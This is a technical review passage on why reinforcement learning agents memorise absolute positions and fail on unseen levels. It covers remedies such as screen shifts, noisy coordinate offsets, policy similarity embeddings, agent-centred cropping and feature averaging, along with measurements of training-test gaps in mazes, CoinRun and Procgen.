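Like the layout agent on the small grid, an agent in this game could still rely on memorisation despite the shifts. The floor moves with everything else and stops where the game screen stops, so its left end is visible against the black margin. An agent could measure the obstacle's distance from that end and look up how far from the same end to jump. When the obstacle is 30 pixels along the floor, this agent would jump from 16 pixels along, which is correct in all 441 placements, but it would still crash when the obstacle is 27 pixels along.

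This agent would have failed on most unseen levels, so the test score shows that training did not produce it. Perhaps locating the end of the floor and measuring everything from there is harder for a network than reacting to the gap between two nearby rectangles. But the augmentation did not force the network to learn the rule it did. Cutting a piece off the floor while leaving the agent and obstacle in place would test whether the end of the floor still influences the agent at all.

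The agent trained with shifts could also clear two obstacles in a row, although it had only ever seen one at a time. This suggests that it had not simply memorised one jump for each level, since it would then have had no stored jump for the second obstacle. Tachet des Combes and colleagues mention this unplanned result as an observation and give no success rate.

### Remedies that did not work

Tachet des Combes and colleagues call using prior knowledge about shifts "effectively trading supervision for generalization". They also tried two methods that need only a label for which training level the agent is in, with no knowledge about shifts.

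One was meta-learning, here a form of training in which an update made for one level should also help on another. With $\theta$ for the network's weights, $L_1$ and $L_2$ for its losses on two randomly chosen training levels and $\alpha$ for the learning rate, the aim is

$$\min_\theta \; L_1(\theta) + L_2\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla L_1(\theta)\big)$$

The second term is the loss on level 2 after a learning step on level 1. For small steps it is roughly $L_2(\theta) - \alpha\, \nabla L_1(\theta) \cdot \nabla L_2(\theta)$, so training favours weights for which the gradients of the two losses point in similar directions. The researchers hoped that such weights would encode something the levels have in common. The agent did no better on unseen levels than with ordinary training, even when they split the training levels into two groups and always drew levels 1 and 2 from different groups. This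 may be because a network that has memorised every training level also has a low loss on both levels, so the objective doesn't penalise memorisation.

The other method was adversarial training. A second network, the discriminator, was trained to identify the level from the outputs of one of the agent's hidden layers, while the agent was trained to solve the levels and prevent the discriminator from identifying them. The agent succeeded at both. The clusters for the different levels disappeared from a two-dimensional plot of the hidden layer's outputs, but the agent still failed on unseen levels.

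That combination could arise if the early layers look up the stored jump position and pass on only the number of pixels left before the jump. The discriminator couldn't identify the level from this number, but the network would still have memorised the level to compute it.

Changing the network did not improve generalisation either. The researchers added max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each region of a feature map, at different depths. They also removed the fully connected layers, a fix the corridor example might suggest. The edge effects that Kayhan and van Gemert measured may be part of the reason these changes failed. The step size of the filters may be another. The three convolutional layers of the original DQN network move their filters in steps of 4, 2 and 1 pixels, so the final feature maps shift neatly only when the picture moves by a multiple of 8 pixels,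 but the jump has to be right to the pixel.

### Learning which states are alike

Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, tried to derive the invariance from good behaviour instead of from a person's knowledge of the game. They treat two states as alike if the best action is the same in both, and stays the same in the states that follow. In a game without randomness, their distance between a state $x$ in one level and a state $y$ in another is

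$$d(x,y) = D\big(\pi^*(x), \pi^*(y)\big) + \gamma\, d(x', y')$$

$\pi^*$ is the best policy, and $x'$ and $y'$ are the next states under it. If the policy is deterministic, $D$ is 0 when the two actions agree and 1 when they differ.

If the agent is five steps from its jump in each of two levels with different obstacle positions, all later actions agree and the distance is 0. If it is three steps from the jump in one level and five in the other, the actions differ twice, when the first agent jumps and when the second does, so the distance is $\gamma^3 + \gamma^5$, or about 1.92 with $\gamma = 0.99$. Two states therefore match if and only if the agent is equally far from the obstacle in both, although the program has no instruction to measure this.

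An extra loss then trains the network using these distances. For each state in one training level, the loss pulls the network's internal vector towards that of the closest matching state in another level and pushes it away from the vectors of the other states there. Agarwal and colleagues call the resulting vectors policy similarity embeddings, or PSEs.

Bisimulation metrics, an older family of distances, compare future rewards instead of future actions. In the jumping game, this groups the wrong states together. The best policy earns 1 at every step and, in this version of the game, a bonus of 100 at the right side, wherever the obstacle is. A state 20 pixels from the start therefore has the same future rewards in every level. As a result, a reward-based distance along the best policy matches states by their absolute position, which the agent should ignore.

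### Eighteen training levels

Agarwal and colleagues combined 26 obstacle positions with 11 floor heights to make 286 levels, and trained agents on 18 of them. The agents learned by imitating recordings of perfect play, not by trial and error. These recordings contain 18 jumps among roughly a thousand steps. The researchers chose the training levels in three ways. The "wide" set was spread out, so many test levels lay between the training levels. The "narrow" set was bunched together, so the agent had to extrapolate. The "random" set was drawn anew for each run.

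They tested each method with and without random convolution, an augmentation that passes every image through a randomly drawn filter. This changes colours and textures but not the positions of objects. The table shows the average percentage of test levels solved over 100 runs.

| Method | Wide | Narrow | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout and weight penalty | 17.8 | 10.2 | 9.3 |
| Bisimulation transfer | 17.9 | 17.9 | 30.9 |
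| PSEs | 33.6 | 9.3 | 37.7 |
| Random convolution | 50.7 | 33.7 | 71.3 |
| Random convolution and bisimulation | 41.4 | 17.4 | 33.4 |
| Random convolution and PSEs | 87.0 | 52.4 | 83.4 |

Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, and a penalty on large weights are standard remedies for overfitting in image recognition. With them, the agent still failed on more than four in five unseen levels. Bisimulation transfer copies actions from the most similar training state. It had an unfair advantage because it needs the rules and rewards of the test levels to find that state.

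Without augmentation, PSEs roughly doubled the score on the wide set but did not help on the narrow one. Combined with random convolution, they scored highest on every set. Even with both methods, agents trained on the narrow set succeeded only on levels close to the training levels, so they had not learned a distance rule that holds across the whole screen.

The 87.0 per cent cannot be compared directly with the 99.8 per cent from shifted screens, because Agarwal and colleagues used more training levels and a different way of learning, and did not include the shifted screen in this comparison. They also tuned each method on more than fifty unseen wide-set levels that are among the 268 test levels, so all the wide scores are probably a little high. The score for random convolution alone depended heavily on the network's random starting weights, with a standard deviation of 24.2 percentage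 points on the wide set.

The researchers tested which part of the method mattered by replacing one part at a time, with random convolution switched on throughout. Replacing the action-based distance with a reward-based one lowered the wide score from 87.0 to 23.1 per cent. Keeping the action-based distance but training the network to reproduce its exact values lowered it to 17.5 per cent. Both scores are worse than with random convolution alone, so adding a poorly chosen notion of similarity can reduce performance.

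The meta-learning result also held up. Agarwal and colleagues report that meta-learning failed in their experiments on the game too.

### When colour matters

Augmentation can lower performance when it teaches the agent to ignore information it needs. In a variant of the game, the agent had to jump over red obstacles but run into green ones, so the right action depended on colour. It trained on 18 levels of each colour. Every method solved nearly all unseen green levels, which are easy. Random convolution, which trains the agent to ignore colour, solved 6.2 per cent of unseen red levels, compared with 19.5 per cent for dropout and the weight penalty. PSEs alone did best with 37.9 per cent, and adding random convolution lowered this to 29.8 per cent.

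A drawback of the method is that it needs to know the best actions in the training levels. If those are available, much of the original problem is already solved. Agarwal and colleagues tested how much errors in these actions matter by computing the distances from a policy that took the wrong action with a set probability. The results stayed close to the best when that probability was at most 40 per cent, though the agent itself still imitated perfect play.

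They also tried PSEs on simulated robots with videos playing in the background. They had no perfect policy for these tasks, so they used one that an agent had learned. Adding PSEs to DrQ, a method that shifts images at random, raised a walking robot's score with unseen videos from 549 to 789. Part of that gain came from the extra training behind the learned policy. When DrQ started from that policy, it scored 709 without PSEs and 829 with them.

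In the same year, *Behavior Predictive Representations for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Courville and Agarwal) reported large gains on the jumping game from a related idea. The researchers trained the agent to predict its own internal representation several steps ahead, in a form that can be used to determine the best future actions.

More recent evidence suggests some caution about learned distances in general. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) compared five reward-based methods on simulated control tasks with added noise and distracting backgrounds, in 370 configurations. The distance loss gave only a marginal benefit when it alone shaped the part of the network that encodes observations. One leading method succeeded largely because it also predicted the next internal state and rescaled the features. The comparison did not include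 PSEs or the jumping game, but its results make it more important to test each ingredient separately, as the swaps described above do.

### Knowing the distance without using it

Arnold and Sha used the game to test whether a network that fails on new levels lacks the right information. They made 140 levels, trained an agent with PPO on half of them, and froze the layers that turn the image into features. They then trained new output layers on the other half, using the frozen features. The agent got plenty of practice on the new levels, unlike in the earlier tests, but it still did worse than an agent trained from scratch.

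The frozen features contained the information needed to choose the right action. A simple linear model could use them to predict the distance to the obstacle with a mean squared error of 0.94, so it was typically off by less than a pixel, and to predict the best action without a single mistake. They differed from features that could adapt to the new levels in how they arranged the states. Arnold and Sha measured how many of each state's five nearest neighbours in the network's feature space had the same best action as that state. The share was 91.41 per cent with frozen features and 98.75 per cent with features that could adapt. Even an untrained network reached 82.98 per cent, because "right" is the best action in almost every state.

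Islam and colleagues measured only whether networks contain information about absolute position. In the jumping game, researchers can also see whether the agent uses that information, because the agent needs to know only its distance from the obstacle.

The jumping game is about the easiest test of whether a method teaches relative position, because it has only one obstacle and one distance to judge. Success is therefore weaker evidence than failure, especially for shifting the screen, because Tachet des Combes and colleagues knew the invariance when they chose that augmentation. Adding a second colour of obstacle was enough to reverse the ranking of random convolution and ordinary regularisation, and most games have many more details that could matter.

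## Shifting object coordinates at random, and other ways to hide absolute position

Tachet des Combes and colleagues shifted pictures, but some agents receive a list of objects with coordinates instead. The equivalent for these agents is to shift the coordinates at random, a method Mingde Zhao calls "noisy shift" in the doctoral thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. Other researchers have hidden absolute position by redrawing each observation around the agent, leaving out the coordinates, or averaging over the whole image inside the network.

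### One offset for all objects

In Zhao's main experiments, the agent moves through an 8 by 8 grid and represents each state as a set of 64 objects, one per cell. Each object is a list of numbers made up of features, which describe what is in the cell, and a position tail, which describes where the cell is. The agent needs the tail because a set has no order, so splitting the network's feature map into separate objects would otherwise lose their positions.

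The network estimates values by using self-attention to update each object's representation with information from the others, then averaging the results. The order of the objects doesn't affect the output, so any information about position has to come from the tails.

For the noisy shift, the tails must be fixed whole numbers, namely the absolute coordinates. Each time the agent encodes a state, the program draws one offset and adds it to all of them:

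```
function encode(observation, max_offset):
    dx = random whole number from 0 to max_offset
    dy = random whole number from 0 to max_offset
    state = empty set
    for each object in observation:
        add (features, x + dx, y + dy) to state
    return state
```

Take three of the objects, the cells with the agent, a key and a door, and two different draws of the offset:

| | No offset | Offset (4, 1) | Offset (11, 6) |
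|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | (2, 3) | (6, 4) | (13, 9) |
| Key | (5, 3) | (9, 4) | (16, 9) |
| Door | (5, 1) | (9, 2) | (16, 7) |
| Key minus agent | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Door minus agent | (3, −2) | (3, −2) | (3, −2) |

When random shifts place the agent in columns 2, 6 and 13, the situation and the right action stay the same. The input still changes each time for a network that uses only the agent's own column, but not for one that uses the differences between objects' coordinates.

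### An untested trick

In the thesis, Zhao calls the shift a "generic trick to enforce better generalization" but reports no comparison between agents with and without it. Zhao is more cautious about environments that never change, saying only that the trick "could potentially enhance the agents' understanding of the dynamics" there.

The idea appeared before the thesis, in *A Consciousness-Inspired Planning Agent for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2021), which has almost the same passage in an appendix, also without a test. The instructions for the paper's code, reproduced on the software index Ecosyste.ms, list six commands for rerunning the experiments. None mentions a coordinate shift, though the instructions refer readers to the main script for other settings.

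The agents that produced the published results encoded position differently. Each object had 24 feature numbers and 8 position numbers, and training adjusted the position numbers along with the rest of the network. The position numbers began as the cell's coordinates measured from each of the grid's four corners, and Zhao found that they "would collapse" without this starting point. The agents' success on new levels is therefore not evidence for the noisy shift. The agents also trained on a new layout in every episode, which already makes a memorised list of positions nearly useless. Zhao and colleagues found that a simpler agent, which flattened the state into a single vector, worked only when they kept one layout fixed.

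The shift doesn't work with trained tails because adding an offset to one cell's tail no longer gives the tail of another cell. With whole numbers, column 3 plus 2 is column 5, but once training has adjusted the numbers for column 3, adding 2 to them may give a combination that matches no column. A programmer could shift the column number first and then look up the trained numbers for the new column, but the lookup table would need an entry for every column an offset can reach.

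Even with fixed whole numbers, measuring from several corners can reveal the offset. In a row with columns 0 to 7, column 2 is 2 steps from the left end and 5 from the right, and the two distances add up to 7 for every column. If the program adds 4 to both, they add up to 15, and the network can calculate the offset from a single object. To keep the sum at 7, the program has to add the offset to distances from the left and subtract it from distances from the right.

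### How the layout gives the offset away

A random offset hides absolute position only if nothing else in the state reveals the offset. Zhao's grid always reveals it, because every cell is in the set. The top left cell's tail is normally (0, 0), so after the shift it equals the offset. The network could also average the column numbers. Their average is 3.5 in the unshifted grid, so an average of 9.5 means the columns have shifted by 6. The network can then subtract the offset to recover the agent's exact position.

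This subtraction takes more computation than reading the agent's column directly, so the agent may not learn it. But finding the goal's position relative to the agent also takes a subtraction, and the shift doesn't obviously make that easier to learn than the first.

A shorter list of objects has the same weakness if the layout never changes. If the key in the table above never moves, "the key is three columns to the right and in the same row" is true from only one cell, and the agent can store an action for that cell, as the layout agent could on the small grid.

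Merging shifted copies does not reduce the number of states in a fixed layout, because no two of its states are shifted copies of each other. On the wrapped 10 by 10 grid, merging cut 10,000 placements to 100, but if the goal stays in one cell, there are only 100 placements before merging.

The shift could still help an agent learn how a fixed world works, as Zhao suggests. Zhao's grids contain lava, and stepping on it ends the episode. With raw coordinates, a network that predicts the next state can memorise that moving right from (3, 4) is fatal, without using the lava in the next cell. With random offsets, it must use either the lava or the distance from a landmark such as the corner. Training may well favour using the lava, because one rule then covers every lava cell, whereas distances from the corner need a separate entry for each. One could test this by training two agents in the same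 fixed grid, one with the shift and one without, and then moving a single lava cell.

### How far to shift, and when to reuse an offset

The published descriptions give neither a range nor a probability distribution for the offset. If the range is small, the shifted coordinates still reveal the agent's approximate position. For example, if the agent can be in any column from 0 to 7 and the offset is a whole number from 0 to 2, a shifted column of 5 means the agent is in column 3, 4 or 5. If the right action is the same in all three, a table that maps observed coordinates to actions still works.

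For the shifted column to leave all eight original columns possible, it has to lie between 7 and $K$. When $K$ is at least 7, the probability of this is

$$\frac{K-6}{K+1}$$

That is 12.5 per cent for $K = 7$ and about 86 per cent for $K = 50$. In the remaining cases, the number is so low or so high that it rules out some columns.

A very large range of offsets creates a different problem, because the network must distinguish column 1,003 from column 1,004 while treating 3 and 1,003 as equivalent. The range should at least cover the coordinates the agent will encounter later. An agent that trains on columns 0 to 7 and will later use a map with columns 0 to 29 needs offsets of up to 22 for its training to include all of those numbers.

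Whether a state and the next state should have the same offset depends on what the network is learning. Zhao describes adding noise "whenever one is encoded", which, read literally, gives each state of a transition its own offset. This is harmless for learning values, because the target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ depends on the next state only through its value, which a legitimate shift doesn't change.

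A network that predicts the next state must be trained with the same offset on the current and next states. The condition for a legitimate shift, $T(gs'|gs,a) = T(s'|s,a)$, applies the same $g$ to both. If the agent steps right from column 2 to column 3 and both states have an offset of 5, it correctly appears to move from column 7 to column 8. If the offset is 5 before the step and 1 after it, the agent appears to move from column 7 to column 4, and the network learns that "right" moves the agent three columns to the left. Tachet des Combes and colleagues avoided this by keeping the offset fixed for a whole episode.

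In Zhao's agent, giving the current and next states different offsets would cause a different error, because the objects are cells, which never move. When the agent takes a step, only the cells' features change. The prediction network copies every tail unchanged from the current state, and the training loss compares each predicted object with the real one that has the same tail, so the program doesn't have to search for the best pairing between two unordered sets. But with offsets of 5 and 1, a tail in column 7 stands for column 2 in the prediction and column 6 in the real next state, so the loss compares different cells. Some cells have no partner. Pairing cells by their order in memory avoids the mismatch, but drawing one offset per transition is simpler. The mismatch can't occur when the agent plans ahead, because it encodes the current state once and all the imagined states keep its tails.

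### Putting the agent at the centre

Instead of training on many random offsets, a programmer can always subtract the agent's own coordinates. If object $i$ is at $p_i$ and the agent is at $p_{\text{agent}}$, any common offset $g$ cancels:

$$(p_i + g) - (p_{\text{agent}} + g) = p_i - p_{\text{agent}}$$

The network then receives the same input for every shifted copy, including copies with offsets that never occurred in training. The designer doesn't have to choose a range of shifts, but the program has to be told which object is the agent.

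Ye, Khalifa and colleagues (2020) tested the equivalent for images in *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization*. They took the location of the avatar, the figure that the agent controls, from the game engine and changed the picture in up to three ways. Translation centres the picture on the avatar and fills the empty space with black. Rotation turns the picture so that the avatar always faces up, and the program turns the chosen action back before passing it to the game. Cropping keeps only the area around the avatar, so it always includes translation.

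They used four games from GVGAI, a framework for two-dimensional arcade games. In *Simple Zelda*, the agent starts in the middle of an open map and must fetch a key and reach a door. The key and door are to its left in all 1,190 training levels and to its right in all 1,190 test levels. *Zelda* adds walls and enemies, and has 5 training levels and 45 test levels. In *Boulderdash*, the agent collects ten diamonds while avoiding enemies and falling boulders. In *Solarfox*, it steers a spaceship that never stops, collecting diamonds and avoiding bullets and the edge of the map. The last two games have 5 training levels designed by people and 50 test levels from a level generator.

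The researchers trained three A2C agents for each combination, each with a network like DQN's. The table shows the average percentage of games won on training levels and then on unseen levels.

| View | *Simple Zelda* | *Zelda* | *Boulderdash* | *Solarfox* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100.0 / 0.0 | 76.7 / 0.4 | 19.0 / 0.0 | 87.7 / 49.0 |
| Translated | 100.0 / 3.8 | 78.7 / 1.0 | 30.0 / 0.2 | 87.0 / 86.1 |
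| Rotated | 100.0 / 70.5 | 81.0 / 1.1 | 12.3 / 0.1 | 29.5 / 1.5 |
| Translated and rotated | 100.0 / 49.0 | 75.0 / 0.9 | 28.3 / 0.0 | 74.0 / 55.1 |
| Cropped | 100.0 / 14.9 | 66.7 / 5.2 | 8.3 / 0.8 | 95.7 / 90.7 |
| Cropped and rotated | 99.9 / 62.9 | 65.7 / 22.0 | 10.7 / 1.0 | 85.5 / 86.4 |

The *Solarfox* results are the strongest evidence for centring. Translation alone raised the win rate on unseen levels from 49.0 to 86.1 per cent and left the training score almost unchanged. Ye and colleagues attribute the gain to the game's dependence on relative distances, since the ship has to stay away from bullets and edges and get close to diamonds. Generated levels may be easier or harder than hand-made ones, which makes the gap between training and test scores hard to interpret, but all the agents faced the same test levels, so their test scores can still be compared.

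In *Simple Zelda*, translation hardly helped. The agent already starts in the middle, so centring the view on it leaves a key on the left where it is. The test levels put the key on the right, a relative position the agent had never seen at the start of a level, and shifting the view cannot produce it. Rotation can produce it because the avatar starts each episode facing a random direction. In the rotated view, a key to its left can therefore appear above, below, left or right of it. A random coordinate shift would presumably also fail here, for the same reason as translation.

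Adding translation to rotation lowered the score from 70.5 to 49.0 per cent. That may partly be chance, because there were only three agents for each setup and the rotated ones had a standard deviation of 10.4 percentage points. In *Solarfox*, agents trained with rotation alone performed very badly, even on the training levels. Ye and colleagues suggest that rotation made relative positions harder to work out from a moving picture. The *Boulderdash* results are little use for judging generalisation because the agents seldom won even in training. The researchers suspect that the agents needed to know how many diamonds they had collected, which the screen didn't show.

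*Zelda* was harder. Without cropping, no combination won more than 1.1 per cent of games on unseen levels. Agents trained with both cropping and rotation won 22.0 per cent, still far below their 65.7 per cent in training.

Cropping can help where centring doesn't because it discards information. A centred picture still shows the whole level, so an agent that memorises layouts can store an action for each picture. After cropping, many places in many levels look alike, such as a corridor with a wall on either side of the avatar and an enemy ahead. An action learned for that cropped picture can carry over to any level where the picture appears, provided the action is also correct there.

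An agent with a cropped view can't reliably choose the right action when that action depends on something outside the crop. If it can't see the key, it doesn't know which way to look for it. Ye and colleagues give the example of an enemy that gets stronger with time, which the avatar should kill early but can't see. They think losing global information did little harm in *Zelda* and *Solarfox*, where actions affect only nearby objects. In *Zelda*, agents with the cropped view won about ten percentage points fewer training games than agents with the unchanged view, but the standard deviations were around 20 points, so the difference could easily be chance.

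In preliminary experiments on *Simple Zelda*, agents barely won on the test levels even when the picture was translated, rotated and cropped. They still went left, although the transformed picture was supposed to hide which way left was. Ye and colleagues traced this to the avatar's own image. The avatar's pixels rotated with the picture, so the agent could tell from them how far the picture had turned, just as the corner cell gives away the transformation in Zhao's grid. Replacing the avatar with a plain square improved the results in every experiment, and the scores in the table come from agents with the square. Replacing all the other objects with squares did not improve the results further.

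### Leaving the coordinates out

The simplest remedy is to leave out absolute coordinates if the agent doesn't need them. *Task Generalisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Schäfer, 2022) reports preliminary experiments in a simulated warehouse, where several agents have to find requested shelves and take them to a drop-off point. Each agent observes a small area around itself, and in one version it also receives its absolute location.

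Schäfer trained agents for 50 million steps in a warehouse whose blocks of shelves were 8 cells high, then tested them in warehouses with blocks 2 to 15 cells high. The agents that received absolute locations could not generalise at all. A second group, which received the surrounding area as an image of 5 by 5 cells without coordinates, did significantly better.

Schäfer's explanation is that coordinates outside the training range made the policies unstable. That fits the taller warehouses, where a wide enough random coordinate shift might have helped by showing the agents those coordinates during training. But the agents should already have seen every coordinate in a smaller warehouse. If they failed there too, a likelier cause is that they had learned what was at each coordinate in the training warehouse, such as an aisle or a drop-off point. The comparison doesn't show how much of the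 improvement came from removing the coordinates, because the second group also received an image instead of a list of numbers.

Training in varied warehouses, with blocks 3 to 10 cells high, helped both groups in warehouses within about that range. In a larger warehouse with a different layout, none of the agents delivered more than a few shelves, and they tended to get stuck. Removing the coordinates gave agents one less thing to memorise, but the local views in the new layout were still too unfamiliar. Even so, after about 20 million steps of further training in the large warehouse, the agents were delivering significantly more than agents that had trained only there.

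Omitting a coordinate is already standard practice in some simulated robot tasks. Gymnasium, a widely used library of reinforcement learning environments, includes several tasks in which a body learns to run or hop in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, the observation by default leaves out the horizontal position of the body's root, the point from which the simulator measures the rest of the body. In Ant it leaves out both horizontal coordinates. The floor is flat and uniform, and the main reward is for forward speed, so a step has the same effect and earns the same reward 5 metres from the start as 50 metres from it. This meets both conditions for a legitimate shift. Height doesn't meet them, because gravity and the floor make a body at knee height behave differently from one a metre higher, so the observation includes it.

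This is an unusually easy case, because the track has no obstacles and the runner has no target location. If there were a hurdle, the agent would need to know its distance from the hurdle, and deleting its own position would make the task impossible unless another input supplied that distance.

### Averaging over the whole image

A programmer can't delete the coordinates from the input of an agent that plays from pixels, but the network's design can make position harder to use. Trumpp and colleagues averaged each of Impala-CNN's final feature maps into a single number before the fully connected layer, and named the result Impoola-CNN. They got the idea while testing a method for removing weights, when a programming mistake removed nearly all the weights of the layer after the feature maps and the agent still played well.

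The agent can still steer after averaging, because deeper layers can detect where objects are relative to each other. If one filter detected the agent and another the goal, their averages would show that both were on the screen but not where. A filter in a deeper layer can combine these responses to detect an agent with a goal to its right. Its average then indicates that the goal is to the right, wherever the pair is on the screen.

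Trumpp and colleagues trained PPO agents on all 16 Procgen games. Their largest Impoola-CNN had 35 per cent fewer parameters than Impala-CNN and scored 17 per cent higher on unseen levels. In the *Bigfish* test, moving the fish changed Impoola-CNN's action probabilities much less than Impala-CNN's. Taking the maximum of each feature map instead of the average also leaves one number per map, but it reduced this sensitivity less.

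The improvement was greatest in games where the agent moves around the screen. In *Coinrun* and *Ninja*, which always draw the agent in the same place, Impala-CNN did better, especially early in training. This makes sense because in an agent-centred view, an object's position on the screen also shows where it is relative to the agent, so a coin in the right half of the picture is to the agent's right. A fully connected layer with separate weights for each place can use this information directly, while averaging discards it, so the convolutional layers have to extract it first. But Impala-CNN had no such advantage in *Caveflyer*, which also has an agent-centred view.

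The advantage also faded with longer training. In the harder version of Procgen, with 1,000 training levels and 100 million steps instead of 200 levels and 25 million steps, Impoola-CNN finished ahead in the agent-centred games. Trumpp and colleagues think position information helps early in training but encourages overfitting later. They also tried a compromise that averages each quarter of a feature map separately, which preserves rough information about position. It matched Impala-CNN in the agent-centred games. In the other games, it did better than Impala-CNN but worse than Impoola-CNN.

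Less memorisation can't explain the whole improvement. In a version with twice the usual number of feature maps, averaging also shrinks the network from 1,441,680 parameters to 409,488, which may make training more stable. Impoola-CNN also scored higher when the agents trained on the full range of levels, where there is no small fixed set to memorise. In the harder setting, it scored higher on the training levels too. But the results in the easier setting with 200 levels suggest that it reduces overfitting, because the two networks scored nearly the same on the training levels and most of the difference appeared on unseen ones.

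## Separate training and test levels: how large the gap is

The gap between an agent's performance on training levels and on unseen levels depends heavily on how many levels it trains on. The main early measurements, from 2018 and 2019, showed that an agent can play thousands of training levels almost perfectly and still fail on many new ones from the same generator.

### Mazes with ordinary and random rewards

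In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained agents in small grid mazes. Each maze has two objects worth 1 point each, two worth −1 each, and a key worth 0.1 that ends the episode, so the best possible score is 2.1. An agent that hasn't taken the key after 200 steps loses a point. The easiest mazes are empty rooms of 9 by 9 cells, and the hardest have internal walls that form tunnels. The agents trained on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes with A3C, a relative of A2C in which several workers collect experience in parallel.

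The researchers then changed the rewards so that an agent had to memorise them. In each training maze, they flipped the sign of each object's reward with probability one half, then kept the signs fixed whenever the agent returned to that maze. A diamond might add a point in one maze and subtract a point in another, so the agent needed to recognise the maze and remember which of its objects gave positive rewards. The test mazes kept their ordinary rewards.

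Each figure in the table is the average score in the empty rooms for the three agents with the best training scores. All columns except the fourth are for convolutional networks.

| Training mazes | Training score | Unseen mazes | Unseen mazes, fully connected network | Training score, random rewards | Unseen mazes, after random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | −0.6 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
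| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With ordinary rewards, the agent's training score was perfect every time, whether it later scored −0.1 or 2.1 in new mazes. With random rewards, the networks memorised 1,000 mazes almost perfectly and a large part of 10,000. But the same kind of network scored 2.0 on new mazes after training on 1,000 mazes with ordinary rewards. The random rewards therefore measure how much a network can memorise, which may be far more than it does memorise when it can learn a general rule.

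The fourth column is relevant to memorising positions because it covers fully connected networks, which have separate weights for every cell from the first layer on. These networks scored as well as the convolutional ones in training but worse on new mazes, regardless of how many mazes they trained on. Zhang and colleagues explain that an object's value doesn't depend on its location, which suits convolutional filters because they work the same way everywhere.

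An agent can memorise one part of a task and generalise on another. One agent, trained on 1,000 mazes with random rewards, learned to navigate but memorised which objects were rewarded in each maze. When the researchers put it at a new starting point in a training maze, it easily found its way round the walls and collected the rewarded objects.

Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, ran a related test on control tasks such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. Here a seed sets the starting state or the position of a target, rather than a layout. They divided the possible states into three regions and multiplied the reward in some or all of them by random numbers between −1 and 1, fixed for each seed. With one training seed, the agents learned the random rewards. With 100 seeds, they mostly learned the true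 reward unless all three regions were randomised, in which case performance collapsed.

They attribute this to the network's limited capacity. Another possible reason, at least for the cart, is that its four-number observation doesn't identify the seed, whereas a maze's picture usually identifies the maze. The same cart observation can therefore lead to different rewards in different seeds. They also point out that the cart is a weak test, because any policy that keeps the pole up to collect some positive reward also does well on the original task.

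With ordinary rewards, a robot arm that throws a ball into a box needed about 5 training seeds to do well on new ones. When there were five boxes and the observation included the number of the target box, a gap between training and test performance remained even with 100 seeds. In a task where the agent uncovers a picture of a handwritten digit patch by patch and names the digit, a gap remained with 10,000 training pictures. The number of training levels an agent needs therefore depends on how much varies between them.

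### CoinRun, RandomMazes and Procgen

Cobbe and colleagues measured the gap in *CoinRun*, a platform game in which the agent starts at the far left and must reach a coin at the far right without touching an obstacle. They trained PPO agents for 256 million steps with two networks, a small one like DQN's and the deeper Impala-CNN. The table shows the percentage of levels solved.

| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, unseen | Impala-CNN, training | Impala-CNN, unseen |
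|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

In *RandomMazes*, the agent looks for a goal in mazes up to 25 cells wide but sees only the 9 by 9 cells around it. Its network carries information from one step to the next. After training on 1,000 mazes, it solved 92.1 per cent of them and 68.1 per cent of new ones. Cobbe and colleagues stress that a sizeable gap remained even at 20,000 training mazes. With 16,000 mazes, the agent solved 99.2 per cent of the training mazes and 87.5 per cent of new ones, and with 32,000 it solved 98.6 and 93.1 per cent. The gap closed at 128,000.

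Keeping the agent at the centre of the image doesn't remove the gap. Both games do this, so the agents can't have memorised their position on the screen. The *RandomMazes* agent could in principle use its memory to count moves from the start. The *CoinRun* agent had no memory, but its gap was still 27 percentage points with 500 training levels and the small network. It must have learned something else that didn't carry over to the test levels, perhaps particular arrangements of platforms and obstacles.

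More levels can also raise the training score. In a harder version of *CoinRun* with coins scattered over many platforms, the average training score fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 15.2 with 409,600. If the agents had only been memorising, the score should have kept falling as levels were added. Cobbe and colleagues think a large set of levels acts as a curriculum, in which skills learned on some levels help with others.

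The Procgen suite extended these measurements to 16 games. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. The agents overfitted strongly to the small sets in almost every game, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. For routine tests, the researchers recommended training on 500 levels in the hard version of the games and 200 in the easy one. They chose 500 because generalisation begins to appear at about that number, so overfitting is still common in standard Procgen results.

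They also trained agents the way researchers usually do on Atari games. The agent always began on the same first level, moved to the next when it succeeded, and started again when it failed. In most games it became competent at the first several levels, though it rarely got past the twentieth. When the researchers then tested the agents on randomly chosen levels, almost nothing the agents had learned worked.

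### Why randomness in the game is not enough

Before separate test levels became common, researchers tried to discourage memorisation by adding randomness to a single game. With no-op starts, the agent does nothing for a random number of steps before it begins to play. With human starts, it takes over at a random point in a recording of a person's game. Machado and colleagues object that the game remains deterministic once play begins, so an agent could store one action sequence for each possible start. No-op starts also make no difference in some games, such as *Freeway*. Machado and colleagues instead recommend sticky actions, which add randomness throughout the episode. The stickiness, usually 0.25, is the probability that the game repeats the previous action instead of executing the new one.

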